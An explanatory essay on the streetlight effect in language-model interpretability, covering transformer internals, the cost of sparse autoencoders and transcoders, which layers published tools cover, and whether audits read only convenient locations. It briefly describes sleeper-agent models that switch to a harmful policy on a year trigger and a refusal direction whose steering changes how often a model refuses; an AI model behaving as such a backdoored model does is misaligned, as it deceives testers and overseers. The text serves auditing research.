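# The streetlight effect in interpretability: how cheap analysis locations shape what gets audited

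## What is the streetlight effect, and what is there to inspect inside a language model?

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easy, even when the thing you want is probably somewhere else. In AI safety, the term is applied to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. Researchers look there for signs of deception, hidden goals and other dangers that a model's answers might not reveal. A large language model has far more internal locations than anyone can examine, so researchers can inspect only some of them, and the worry is that they choose the ones that are easiest to inspect.

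The name comes from a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a lamppost. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a post to a mailing list on American dialects, cites a 1932 version from a Boy Scout magazine in which a Mr. Snoop, rather than a drunk, is looking for five dollars he dropped a block away. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan named the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search", and he thought it wasted much effort in the behavioural sciences. The linguist Noam Chomsky told the joke more forgivingly, saying that science looks where the light is because it has no other choice. Searching under the lamppost wastes time if the searcher remembers dropping the keys in the park. But if he has no idea where they fell, he does well to start in the light, as The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the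 lamppost* (2023) points out, so long as he is ready to search in the dark later.

Plant collecting provides a measured example of the streetlight effect. In *Assessing the Geographic Representativeness of Genebank Collections*, Hijmans, Garrett and colleagues (2000) measured the distance to the nearest road for 1,051 wild potato samples that 18 expeditions had gathered in Bolivia between 1953 and 1994. Sixty percent came from within 2 km of a road, compared with 22% expected for points scattered at random over the area where wild potatoes grow. Samples were also concentrated near towns, though less strongly, with 33% coming from within 40 km of a departmental capital, against an expected 21%. Hijmans and colleagues attribute the bias mostly to limited time, because an expedition that has to cover a vast stretch of the Andes cannot go far from the main road.

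Cost had a lot to do with the skew in the search, but it is much less clear whether the genebanks lost anything by it. Building and farming destroy wild plants mainly near roads and cities, so the collectors may by accident have saved the populations in most danger. They may also have stored many common weeds that grow well along roadsides. Hijmans and colleagues raise both possibilities but could not choose between them from distances alone, since that would take genetic comparisons of roadside and remote plants. The databases also held no record of where collectors had searched and found nothing. Interpretability has a similar gap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that studies often report carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results and coverage statistics.

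### The anatomy of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as most interpretability researchers now do: each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, and every component in every layer reads from that stream and adds its output back to it.

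Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. The MLP block comes after the heads and works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Researchers have traced a good deal of factual recall to the MLP blocks.

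The arithmetic is simple if one ignores some rescaling steps. Write hₙ for the residual stream at one position after layer n, aₙ for the summed output of that layer's heads, and mₙ for the output of its MLP block. Then

hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + mₙ

and, working backwards, hₙ equals the starting vector h₀ plus everything that every head and MLP block up to layer n has added. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

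The residual stream appeals to inspectors largely because it is this sum. One reading late in the model includes contributions from everything upstream at that position. But an inspector can't tell from the total alone which component added what, and a later component can cancel what an earlier one added.

Some models replace the single MLP block with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router, a small network that picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a model with downloadable weights, has 256 experts in most of its layers. The router picks eight of them per token, and another expert always runs. Anyone inspecting such a model can also examine the router's choices and the experts, most of which don't run for any given token.

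### One short prompt, 840 places to read

Take the prompt A B C A B, an example from Barez and colleagues, and treat each letter as one token. A model that has picked up the pattern continues with C, because C followed B the last time. In a very small transformer, with two layers and no MLP blocks, researchers have worked out how this happens:

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token one position to the right. The vector at the third position, which belongs to C, now also carries a mark that B came just before.
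2. A head in the second layer, working at the last position (the second B), gives a high weight to whichever position carries that mark. It copies C from there into the residual stream at the last position.
3. The final matrix turns that vector into scores, and C comes out on top.

The second of these heads is called an induction head. Larger models use more heads for this task, along with MLP blocks, but the principle is the same.

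Even in this toy example, where an inspector reads makes a large difference. An inspector who reads the last position after the first layer finds no sign of the coming C, but both C and the mark are present two positions to the left in the same layer. Depth also matters. Barez and colleagues sketch applying the final scoring matrix early, at each layer of a twelve-layer model. C enters the twenty most likely next tokens at layer 6 and reaches first place only at the end. Relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers, lets researchers compare models of different sizes. Layer 6 of 12 has a relative depth of 0.5.

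An analysis location is a combination of a layer, a component within that layer, and a token position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At each position in each layer, an inspector could read the output of each of the 12 heads, the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after both, for a total of 14 locations. Across all 12 layers and the five tokens of A B C A B, there are 840 locations.

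Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by present standards, has 32 layers of 32 heads. Counted the same way, it has 1,088 places to inspect per token, or more than a million in a conversation of a thousand tokens. Someone who reads the residual stream at one layer and one token has inspected one of them. They have seen more than that ratio suggests, because the residual stream is a running sum and neighbouring locations overlap heavily. How much the overlap helps is an empirical question, and much of the argument about streetlights depends on the answer.

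### The tools

A linear probe is the simplest instrument. The researcher collects activations at one location for labelled examples, say honest and dishonest answers, and fits a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. A probe that works shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but later layers may not use it.

A dictionary, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), can be trained without labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list several times longer than the activation. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, after whatever seems to activate it in a large body of text. They train each standard SAE on activations from one location, so inspecting another layer, or the attention heads instead of the residual stream, normally requires another dictionary.

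Transcoders resemble dictionaries, but they imitate a computation. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output using a small number of active features, which gives researchers a readable approximation of what the block does. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all the model's MLP blocks at once, and its features at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It does not model attention, so researchers who use one to trace how a model reached an answer take the attention weights from the original run as given. The trace therefore does not show why a head attended where it did.

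The tools described so far only read activations. To find out what an activation causes, a researcher has to change it. Steering does this by adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. One well-known direction is the average activation on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it complies with. Adding or subtracting this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses.

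Ablation removes an activation or sets it to a neutral value, and patching replaces it with the activation from a run on a different input. If the output changes, the location matters to the behaviour, but it may still matter if nothing changes, because models often carry the same information along several routes.

Activation verbalizers, the newest of these tools, are language models that describe another model's activations in words. In the version from *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researcher writes a prompt with a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary language, then injects the activations at the placeholders. Another version, the natural language autoencoder, adds a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training favours descriptions that make this possible. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions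 include verifiably false claims about the text the model was processing, and that more training does not make them less frequent. Verbalizers are also used in a narrow range of locations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) observes that researchers apply them mostly to the residual stream.

### What a white-box audit is for

People usually check a language model by giving it prompts and judging its answers. Any such test uses a finite set of prompts, so it can miss a flaw that only other prompts trigger. For example, researchers have built models called sleeper agents, one of which behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a harmful policy when the year is 2024. A tester who never writes 2024 would see nothing wrong, even though the harmful policy is already in the model. A white-box audit also examines the model's internals, in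 the hope of catching flaws that the test prompts don't trigger.

Reading a model's activations helps only when they contain something that the conversation does not, such as a secret that someone has trained into the model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* builds this limit into a definition, under which a monitor with access to activations can outperform a careful reader of the transcript only in such cases. In practice, the tools do not always help. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave under different circumstances, and agents with activation-reading tools did no better than agents with the transcript alone. The value of a white-box audit therefore lies in finding problems that the transcript does not reveal, and finding them depends a good deal on whether the auditor reads the right place in the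 model.

### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say that interpretability has a streetlight problem are making three claims at once, though they do not always notice.

Part of the streetlight claim is that convenience steers where researchers look. In their advice on dictionaries, Barez and colleagues call the residual stream of the middle layers the "most studied regime" and attention outputs the least studied site. Convenience may explain this, as it did for the potatoes collected near roads in Bolivia, but researchers may also favor the middle layers because there is more to see there. Barez and colleagues credit those layers with the richest feature structure. Heavy study of one location is evidence of a streetlight effect only if expense, convenient software or the supply of ready-made dictionaries explains it better than scientific interest does. As with the 60% figure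 from Bolivia, we also need a baseline, which here is the share of studies that would examine that location if convenience played no part.

The next claim is that safety-relevant computation, or at least enough of it to matter, happens outside the locations researchers usually study. Testing this requires experiments that read and intervene at many locations in the same model and compare the results. Counting studies can't settle it. If the signals auditors care about are easy to find in the middle of the residual stream, where research is concentrated, then the skew in the research does little harm.

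The third claim, that audits miss problems as a result, could be false even if the other two are true. A hidden goal might depend on attention heads that nobody examines and still leave a clear trace in the residual stream, which auditors do examine. An auditor can also read the right location and find nothing because the probe is poor. The most direct test of the claim uses planted-problem models, which researchers train to have a known flaw. Researchers can give such a model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, vary the locations those auditors may read, and count how often the auditors find it.

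## What does each inspection location cost, and which have published tools?

Convenience can steer auditors towards certain locations only if those locations take less work to inspect than others or have more ready-made tools. These two factors need separate accounts, because a dictionary may take a lot of compute to train but almost none to download. Once someone publishes the first dictionary for a location, later auditors can inspect that location without training their own.

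### The price of a dictionary

A dictionary has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. Call the activation x, a vector of d numbers, and let F be the number of features. Then

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E is a matrix with F rows and d columns, D is a matrix with d rows and F columns, and b and c are lists of offsets. The function σ sets most of the F strengths to zero, either by keeping only the largest few or by dropping any that fall below a learned threshold. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this sum as small as possible:

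‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The left-hand term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The other term penalises using many features on one token, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each choice of λ gives a different dictionary, so publishers often release several for the same location.

Nearly all the arithmetic happens in the two matrices, which have d × F entries each. For every token, encoding takes one multiplication and one addition per entry of E, or 2dF operations, and decoding takes another 2dF. Working out how to adjust the matrices costs about twice as much as running them, which adds 8dF. That makes 12dF per token, and over T tokens

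training operations ≈ 12 × d × F × T.

The training data are the activations themselves. One site produces d numbers per token, so storing them takes d × T numbers.

Google's figures roughly match both formulas. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 2 models. For a dictionary of 131,072 features, one batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips running at about half their rated speed, which is roughly 22 trillion operations. The compute formula gives 23 trillion for vectors of 3,584 numbers, the width of Gemma 2 9B. Storing 8 billion tokens' worth of activations from one site in that model took about 100 tebibytes at 4 bytes a number, and the storage formula gives 104.

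Neither formula contains the layer number. Every layer of the residual stream has the same d, and so do the outputs that attention and MLP blocks add to it. A dictionary for layer 5 therefore takes as much compute to train as one for layer 40. If anything, early layers take less, because a researcher who wants only layer 5 can stop running the model there. Compute limits how many locations anyone can cover, but it gives little reason to prefer the middle layers to the early or late ones.

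### An 80-layer example

Take a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Suppose a researcher wants dictionaries of 65,536 features, trains them on 4 billion tokens and stores each number in 2 bytes. The activations from one site take up

8,192 × 4 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 66 terabytes.

Each layer has three sites (the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output), for a total of 240 locations, and storing their activations takes about 16 petabytes. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter per token.

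| | One location | All 240 locations |
|---|---|---|
| Stored activations | 66 terabytes | 16 petabytes |
| Numbers in the dictionaries | 1.07 billion | 258 billion |
| Operations to train the dictionaries | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to run the model over the text | up to 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

For a single location, running the model takes up to twenty times as much compute as training the dictionary. But one run can supply activations for all 240 locations, so each additional location adds little compute if the researcher collects everything at once. A researcher who later wants another layer has to run the model again unless they saved its activations. Lieberum and colleagues saved theirs, and calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. They add that training directly from a running model makes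 sense when disk space is short or when the researcher already knows the exact settings to use.

Disk space may well be a harder obstacle than compute for an outside group. At 400 trillion operations a second, a reasonable rate for an Nvidia H100 chip, training all 240 dictionaries would take about six months on one chip, or less than a week on thirty. Sixteen petabytes would fill 800 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The drives also have to be fast, because training one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second. These estimates leave out failed runs and the extra dictionaries for different values of λ, of which the Gemma Scope release has about five per location and width.

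Training on fewer tokens offers the largest potential savings. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens for Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model. One measure is how well the model still predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation, where 1 means no loss. One type of dictionary with about 64,000 features scored 0.984 after 5 million randomly chosen tokens and 0.989 after 500 million. A score for how well automatically written descriptions fit the features also rose only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.866.

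With 5 million tokens, the activations for all 240 locations in the 80-layer example would shrink from 16 petabytes to about 20 terabytes, which fits on one large drive. But there are reasons to hesitate before relying on so few tokens for an audit. As the paper's subtitle, *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, indicates, dictionaries with similar scores may still contain different features. The dictionaries are also likely to represent rare concepts less well. A concept that comes up once in a million tokens would appear about five times in the smaller training set, and a hidden flaw may be that rare.

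Training compute rises quickly with dictionary size because F and T tend to grow together. Gemma Scope trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens and those of about a million features on 16 billion. A million-feature dictionary therefore took 64 × 4 = 256 times as many operations as a 16,000-feature one at the same site.

### Tools that connect layers

A transcoder for a single layer costs about as much as a dictionary of the same size, because it too has one encoder and one decoder. A cross-layer transcoder needs many more decoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the equation for its prediction of the MLP output at layer n:

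ŷₙ = D₁→ₙ f₁ + D₂→ₙ f₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙ fₙ

Here fₖ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and Dₖ→ₙ is the decoder that carries their effect to layer n. Layer 1 has one incoming decoder, layer 2 has two, and a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 in total, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of decoders. An 80-layer model needs 3,240 decoders, compared with 80 for a separate transcoder in each layer. With 65,536 features per layer, as in the example above, the cross-layer version would contain about 1.8 trillion numbers and the separate transcoders 86 billion.

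Most of the arithmetic is avoidable because only a few features are active on any token, and the rest are just multiplied by zero. Sparse kernels are low-level programs that skip those multiplications. Encoding still involves every feature, but the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the number of layers, and decoding takes little compute. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that with sparse kernels, the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

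The kernels don't reduce memory use, however. Any feature might become active on the next token, so every decoder has to stay in memory, and the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues had to split the decoders across many chips. They saved time by starting from features that single-layer tools had already learned, but still found that multi-layer tools took much more compute to train.

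Anthropic has built cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a significant up-front cost and say that single-layer transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can be used instead. In a joint 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, confirm that cross-layer transcoders take more computation and memory than single-layer ones with the same number of features. At that time, Circuit Tracer, an open-source program that traces a model's computation with transcoders, covered Gemma 2 2B, a 1B Llama and Qwen3-4B. The review describes the extension to larger models as ongoing work.

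### Probes and neurons

A linear probe on the 80-layer model has 8,192 weights and one offset. Training it on one activation from each of 10,000 labelled examples requires 164 megabytes of data. Activations from all 240 locations come to 39 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. Running the model once over the examples can collect them all.

Labelling is what costs money here. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a dictionary is trained once and yields millions of features, whereas each new probe may need its own specially built set of examples. To build a probe, the researcher also has to know what to look for. In one test, the team asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it claimed to have forgotten it, which is impossible for a transformer. Using a dictionary, they found that a feature for internal conflict was active just before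 the reply. When they strengthened that feature, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They say they might not have thought to look for internal conflict beforehand.

Reading neurons requires no extra training, because the model computes their values whenever it runs. Llama 3.3 70B has 28,672 neurons in each MLP block, or 2.3 million across its 80 layers, and collecting their values takes about the same effort at every layer. The usual objection is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so its activity is hard to interpret.

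Limited compute is therefore no reason for a researcher with a labelled dataset to probe only one layer. But with dictionaries, every additional location requires another round of training and perhaps another 66 terabytes of disk. If compute and storage requirements concentrate research on a few layers, dictionary studies should cluster more tightly than probe studies do.

### Why Anthropic chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet

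In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, among the first for a commercial language model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and all three used the residual stream halfway through the model.

Anthropic chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer numbers per token than the MLP layer, so a dictionary takes less compute to train and run. Anthropic did not publish Claude's dimensions, but in Llama 3.3 70B the stream has 8,192 numbers and the MLP block has 28,672 neurons, so a dictionary with the same number of features would take 3.5 times as much compute on the neurons. The saving disappears if the researcher reads the MLP block's output after the block has shrunk it back to the same size as the stream, as Google later did.

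Another reason was cross-layer superposition. Training doesn't force a model to build a concept within a single layer, so the work can be spread across several. Suppose the MLP block at layer 20 writes 40% of a direction into the residual stream, the block at layer 30 writes another 30%, and the block at layer 50 writes the rest. A dictionary trained on any one block's output captures only a fragment, which may be too weak to recognise. The residual stream is a running sum, so by layer 40 it holds 70% of the direction in one place.

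Templeton and colleagues admit that this is only a partial remedy. A dictionary at layer 40 cannot include what layer 50 adds later, and they think that features which depend partly on later layers cannot be interpreted properly from an earlier one. Taken alone, this is a reason to read near the end of the model.

The researchers chose the middle layer because earlier research led them to expect interesting, abstract features there. Cost had some influence on which component they read, and it helps explain why they trained dictionaries on one layer instead of all of them. They found features for deception, flattery and security flaws in code, among many others, but had no dictionaries at other layers to compare them with.

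Templeton and colleagues doubted that anyone could extend this to the whole model, because they thought finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing than training the model had. The 80-layer example needed far less because its dictionaries were smaller. Training them for all 240 locations took only about 0.1% of the roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train a 70B model on 15 trillion tokens. If each dictionary had 34 million features and were trained on 16 billion tokens, the same 240 locations would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice as many as training the model. Even that might not be enough, since the team suspected that its own largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of a full list. A large company can afford a rough look at every location, but a complete inventory using these methods may be too expensive for anyone.

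### What Google has released

Gemma Scope (2024) was the first large public set of dictionaries to cover every layer of a model. It contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. To build it, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. They note that most earlier dictionary research on modern models had studied the residual stream at a single layer.

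Coverage is uneven across the models. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer. The 27B model has them only for the residual stream, in three layers about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The million-feature dictionaries for the smaller models also cover only the residual stream at those three depths, as do the dictionaries for the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model, which is closer to what the public uses.

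Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, filled in many of these gaps. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the official announcement, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times the earlier figure, and over a trillion parameters in total across the trained tools. The release covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has a transcoder and dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. To keep costs down, the team made the chat dictionaries by adjusting the base ones on chat data instead of training them from scratch.

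Here too, some depths have better tools than others. Every layer has dictionaries in two sizes, about 16,000 and 256,000 features. Four layers in each model, at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85, have a wider range of sizes and more settings for the number of active features. Dictionaries with a million features exist only at those four depths and only for the residual stream. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers together, cover the same four layers. Cross-layer transcoders are available only for the two smallest models, 270M and 1B, which is consistent with memory being the main constraint.

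In the model card for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google recommends the four-depth set to everyone except those tracing full circuits, and assumes users will choose residual-stream dictionaries when it advises on size. This advice is sensible for newcomers, but it also directs many users to the same 4 of the 27B model's 62 layers, even though Google has trained dictionaries for the other 58 too.

### What exists for other models

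Other publishers have covered much less. Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of residual-stream dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. A separate Alibaba group's release, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, added dictionaries for the attention and MLP outputs of two small Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes that release and compares it with earlier ones, including Fudan University's Llama Scope. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published dictionaries for single layers of two Llama models, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also lists one dictionary each for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b. The researcher Andy Arditi trained another set for gpt-oss-20b, according to Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* page.

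| Release | Model and parameters | Layers | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | All | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 0–8 of 36 | Residual stream |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | All | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | Residual stream |
| Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b (21B) | Several of 24 | Residual stream |
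| Goodfire | gpt-oss-20b (21B) | 15 of 24 | Residual stream |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | Residual stream |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 80 | Residual stream |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 37 of 61 | Residual stream |

Published tools cover less of the larger models. Gemma models up to 27 billion parameters have dictionaries for every layer and all three components. At 35 billion, every layer still has a dictionary, but only for the residual stream. The 70B and 671B models in the table have dictionaries for only one layer each. The four layers Goodfire chose are all at relative depths between 0.59 and 0.63, so anyone who relies on its tools reads at about the same place in four quite different models.

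The formulas account for some of this. He and colleagues say large collections of dictionaries are still expensive to train, and they have so far finished only nine layers of Qwen3-8B, though they plan to do the rest. With the settings they used, each of those dictionaries took about 3.6 times as many operations to train as an equally wide one for Qwen3-1.7B, because both the vectors and the training text were longer. The nine finished layers are the ones nearest the input, although researchers usually prefer the middle layers.

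However, a model's parameter count can be a poor guide to how much compute it takes to train a dictionary. The largest model in *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, splits its MLP blocks into experts and has vectors of only 2,048 numbers, the same as the 1.7B model. For the same number of features and tokens, training a dictionary for one layer takes no more compute than it does for the 1.7B model. *Qwen-Scope*'s 27B model has no experts and has vectors of 5,120 numbers, so each layer's dictionary takes 2.5 times as much compute.

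Dictionary quality also varies by component, even with the same training budget. He et al. found that dictionaries for attention outputs preserved the model's predictions less well than those for the residual stream or MLP outputs, whereas Lieberum et al. had found that residual-stream dictionaries degraded predictions the most.

### Catalogues, and the models they leave out

Two free tools make published dictionaries easy to use. SAELens, a software library, lists the available dictionaries and loads one in a few lines of code. Its quick-start example loads a dictionary for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can browse features, see which texts activate them and use them to steer a model, even without a suitable computer of their own. Its search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors.

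As of October 2026, Neuronpedia's catalogue also lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Older entries cover GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, both tiny by current standards. When Neuronpedia added Llama 3.3 70B, using Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary, it called the model "our biggest model yet". Activation verbalizers have begun to appear too. Neuronpedia hosts one on Hugging Face for Gemma 3 27B and another for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B, at a relative depth of 0.66.

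The catalogue has no dictionaries for many of the largest open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 4, Moonshot's Kimi models and Zhipu's GLM models, or for any Mistral model. It lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a supported model, but no dictionary release carries that name. A missing entry doesn't prove that nobody has trained a dictionary. For example, the catalogue's releases omit Goodfire's dictionary for DeepSeek-R1, which has been available elsewhere. Outsiders cannot normally obtain activations from commercial models such as Claude and Gemini, so only the developers can train dictionaries for them.

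The computing needed to train a dictionary probably doesn't explain the absence of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI says the model has 117 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion, but both use vectors of 2,880 numbers, so training a dictionary for one layer would take the same number of operations in either. Running the larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much computing per token, because it uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time and the smaller one uses 3.6 billion. However, it needs far more memory, so many machines that can run gpt-oss-20b can't load it.

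## Does interpretability research cluster where the tools are?

Gaps in the supply of dictionaries distort research only if researchers choose what to study partly by which tools are available. Before most of those dictionaries existed, critics were already accusing the field of choosing what was easy to study. In his 2023 blog post *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper complained that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, had come from "streetlight interpretability" projects, "often with cherrypicked models and tasks".

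Casper had set two puzzles to see whether the methods also worked on problems their users had not picked. Each puzzle was a small trained network, and solvers had to recover the rule Casper had used to label its training data. The first network classified images of handwritten digits, which the rule labeled 1 if they were very similar to or very different from one particular picture, and 0 otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it and showed that the network had learned detectors for the picture and for its opposite.

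The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but did not recover the rule, and argued that doing so was impractical. The network seemed to guess each label from nearby points instead of following a procedure. Casper took this as a warning that researchers who pick tasks with tidy solutions may come to expect tidy algorithms inside every network. But one puzzle is weak evidence for that, and both networks were toy models, as Casper admits. One person found the first network's rule without interpretability, by playing with the model after Casper gave a hint.

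*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), a review that Casper co-wrote, lists "Streetlight Interpretability" among the unsolved problems of circuit discovery. Circuit discovery is the search for the components that carry out a given task. Researchers deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, which makes circuit discovery look easier than it would be for an arbitrary task. Attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

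Casper's complaint is about models and tasks, and the review's is about tasks. Neither covers layers or components, so the claim that matters most for audits, that inspectors keep reading the same few locations, needs separate evidence.

The usual defence of working on easy problems is that immature methods need them. A commenter on Casper's post argued that toy problems are open to more people, take less investment and isolate one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can later discard whatever fails to scale. Sharkey and colleagues compare suitable networks to the fruit fly in biology, which lets researchers check each other's results and build up shared tools. They want such a network to be easy and cheap to use and representative of a broad range of systems, but say that those used so far, such as GPT-2, meet only some of their criteria. Casper accepts exploratory work but objects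 to how much of the field's effort it takes up, and replied that toy problems had helped to make the field relatively unproductive. The defence is a good reason to start with easy problems, but it gets weaker the longer researchers stay with them.

### What people have counted

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) measured how far the models that researchers study lag behind the best ones available. Of the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' primer on transformers, they kept the 184 from 2019 or later that ran experiments on open transformer models. For each paper they recorded the largest model and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, although much better open models had come out. The size gap also grew. In 2019–2020 the median openly released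 model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had an interest in finding a gap, because they were introducing a shared service that runs experiments on very large models for researchers who lack the hardware. Their count also stops in 2024 and uses the reference list of one survey, which is not a random sample of the field. They suggest that engineering barriers explain part of the gap, and note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs a terabyte of GPU memory. But that can't explain most of the papers on models scoring below 40%, because Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scores about 60% and runs on a single GPU.

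Research on what transformers know about syntax, a neighbouring field, shows a similar pattern. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers and found that BERT, a Google model from 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and the four most-studied models for 62%. The review attributes BERT's share to its early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. It also found that most research covered grammatical phenomena that are relatively easy to test with existing tools, especially in English.

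Their review also comes closest to counting which components papers study. Among the 140 papers they class as mechanistic, analysis at a global level, such as the residual stream, is clearly the most common, although many papers also examine smaller units such as neurons. Nobody seems to have counted which layers interpretability papers study. A fuller count of components could start from *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), which labels studies by the component they work on.

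Without such counts, nobody can test the prediction from the previous section that dictionary studies should cluster on fewer layers than probe studies do.

### The reasons authors give

Two searches of the preprint site arXiv gave a small sample of 19 papers. A search for safety papers since June 2025 whose authors chose a model because open dictionaries existed for it returned ten, and a search for Gemma Scope returned nine. The tally covers all 19 but counts only reasons stated where the authors describe their models, layers or dictionaries, so it may miss reasons given elsewhere. Both searches favour papers that rely on published tools, so the sample can't show how common such papers are, only how some authors made their choices.

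Eight of the 19 papers state a reason, and in four of them it is what was available.

The plainest case is *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026), which compares what a model internally represents as true with the reasoning it writes out. It uses layer 12 of Gemma 2B and layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B because these were "the only SAE hooks available". It uses layer 12 again for Qwen3-1.7B, for consistency, but that layer is two thirds of the way through Gemma 2B's 18 layers and less than halfway through Qwen3-1.7B's 28. The paper adds that the choice fits earlier findings about middle and late layers. That may be true, but by the paper's own account, no other layer was available in two of the three models.

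They had more choice than they thought. Llama Scope covers every layer of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Goodfire had published a dictionary for layer 19 of the chat version. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contains a similar mistake. It reports that, to the researchers' knowledge, no public transcoders exist for three of their models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama Scope has transcoders for that model. The researchers also had to pick Gemma Scope's transcoders by hand because SAELens could not yet load them. Busy researchers can easily overlook a tool that is missing from the usual catalogue.

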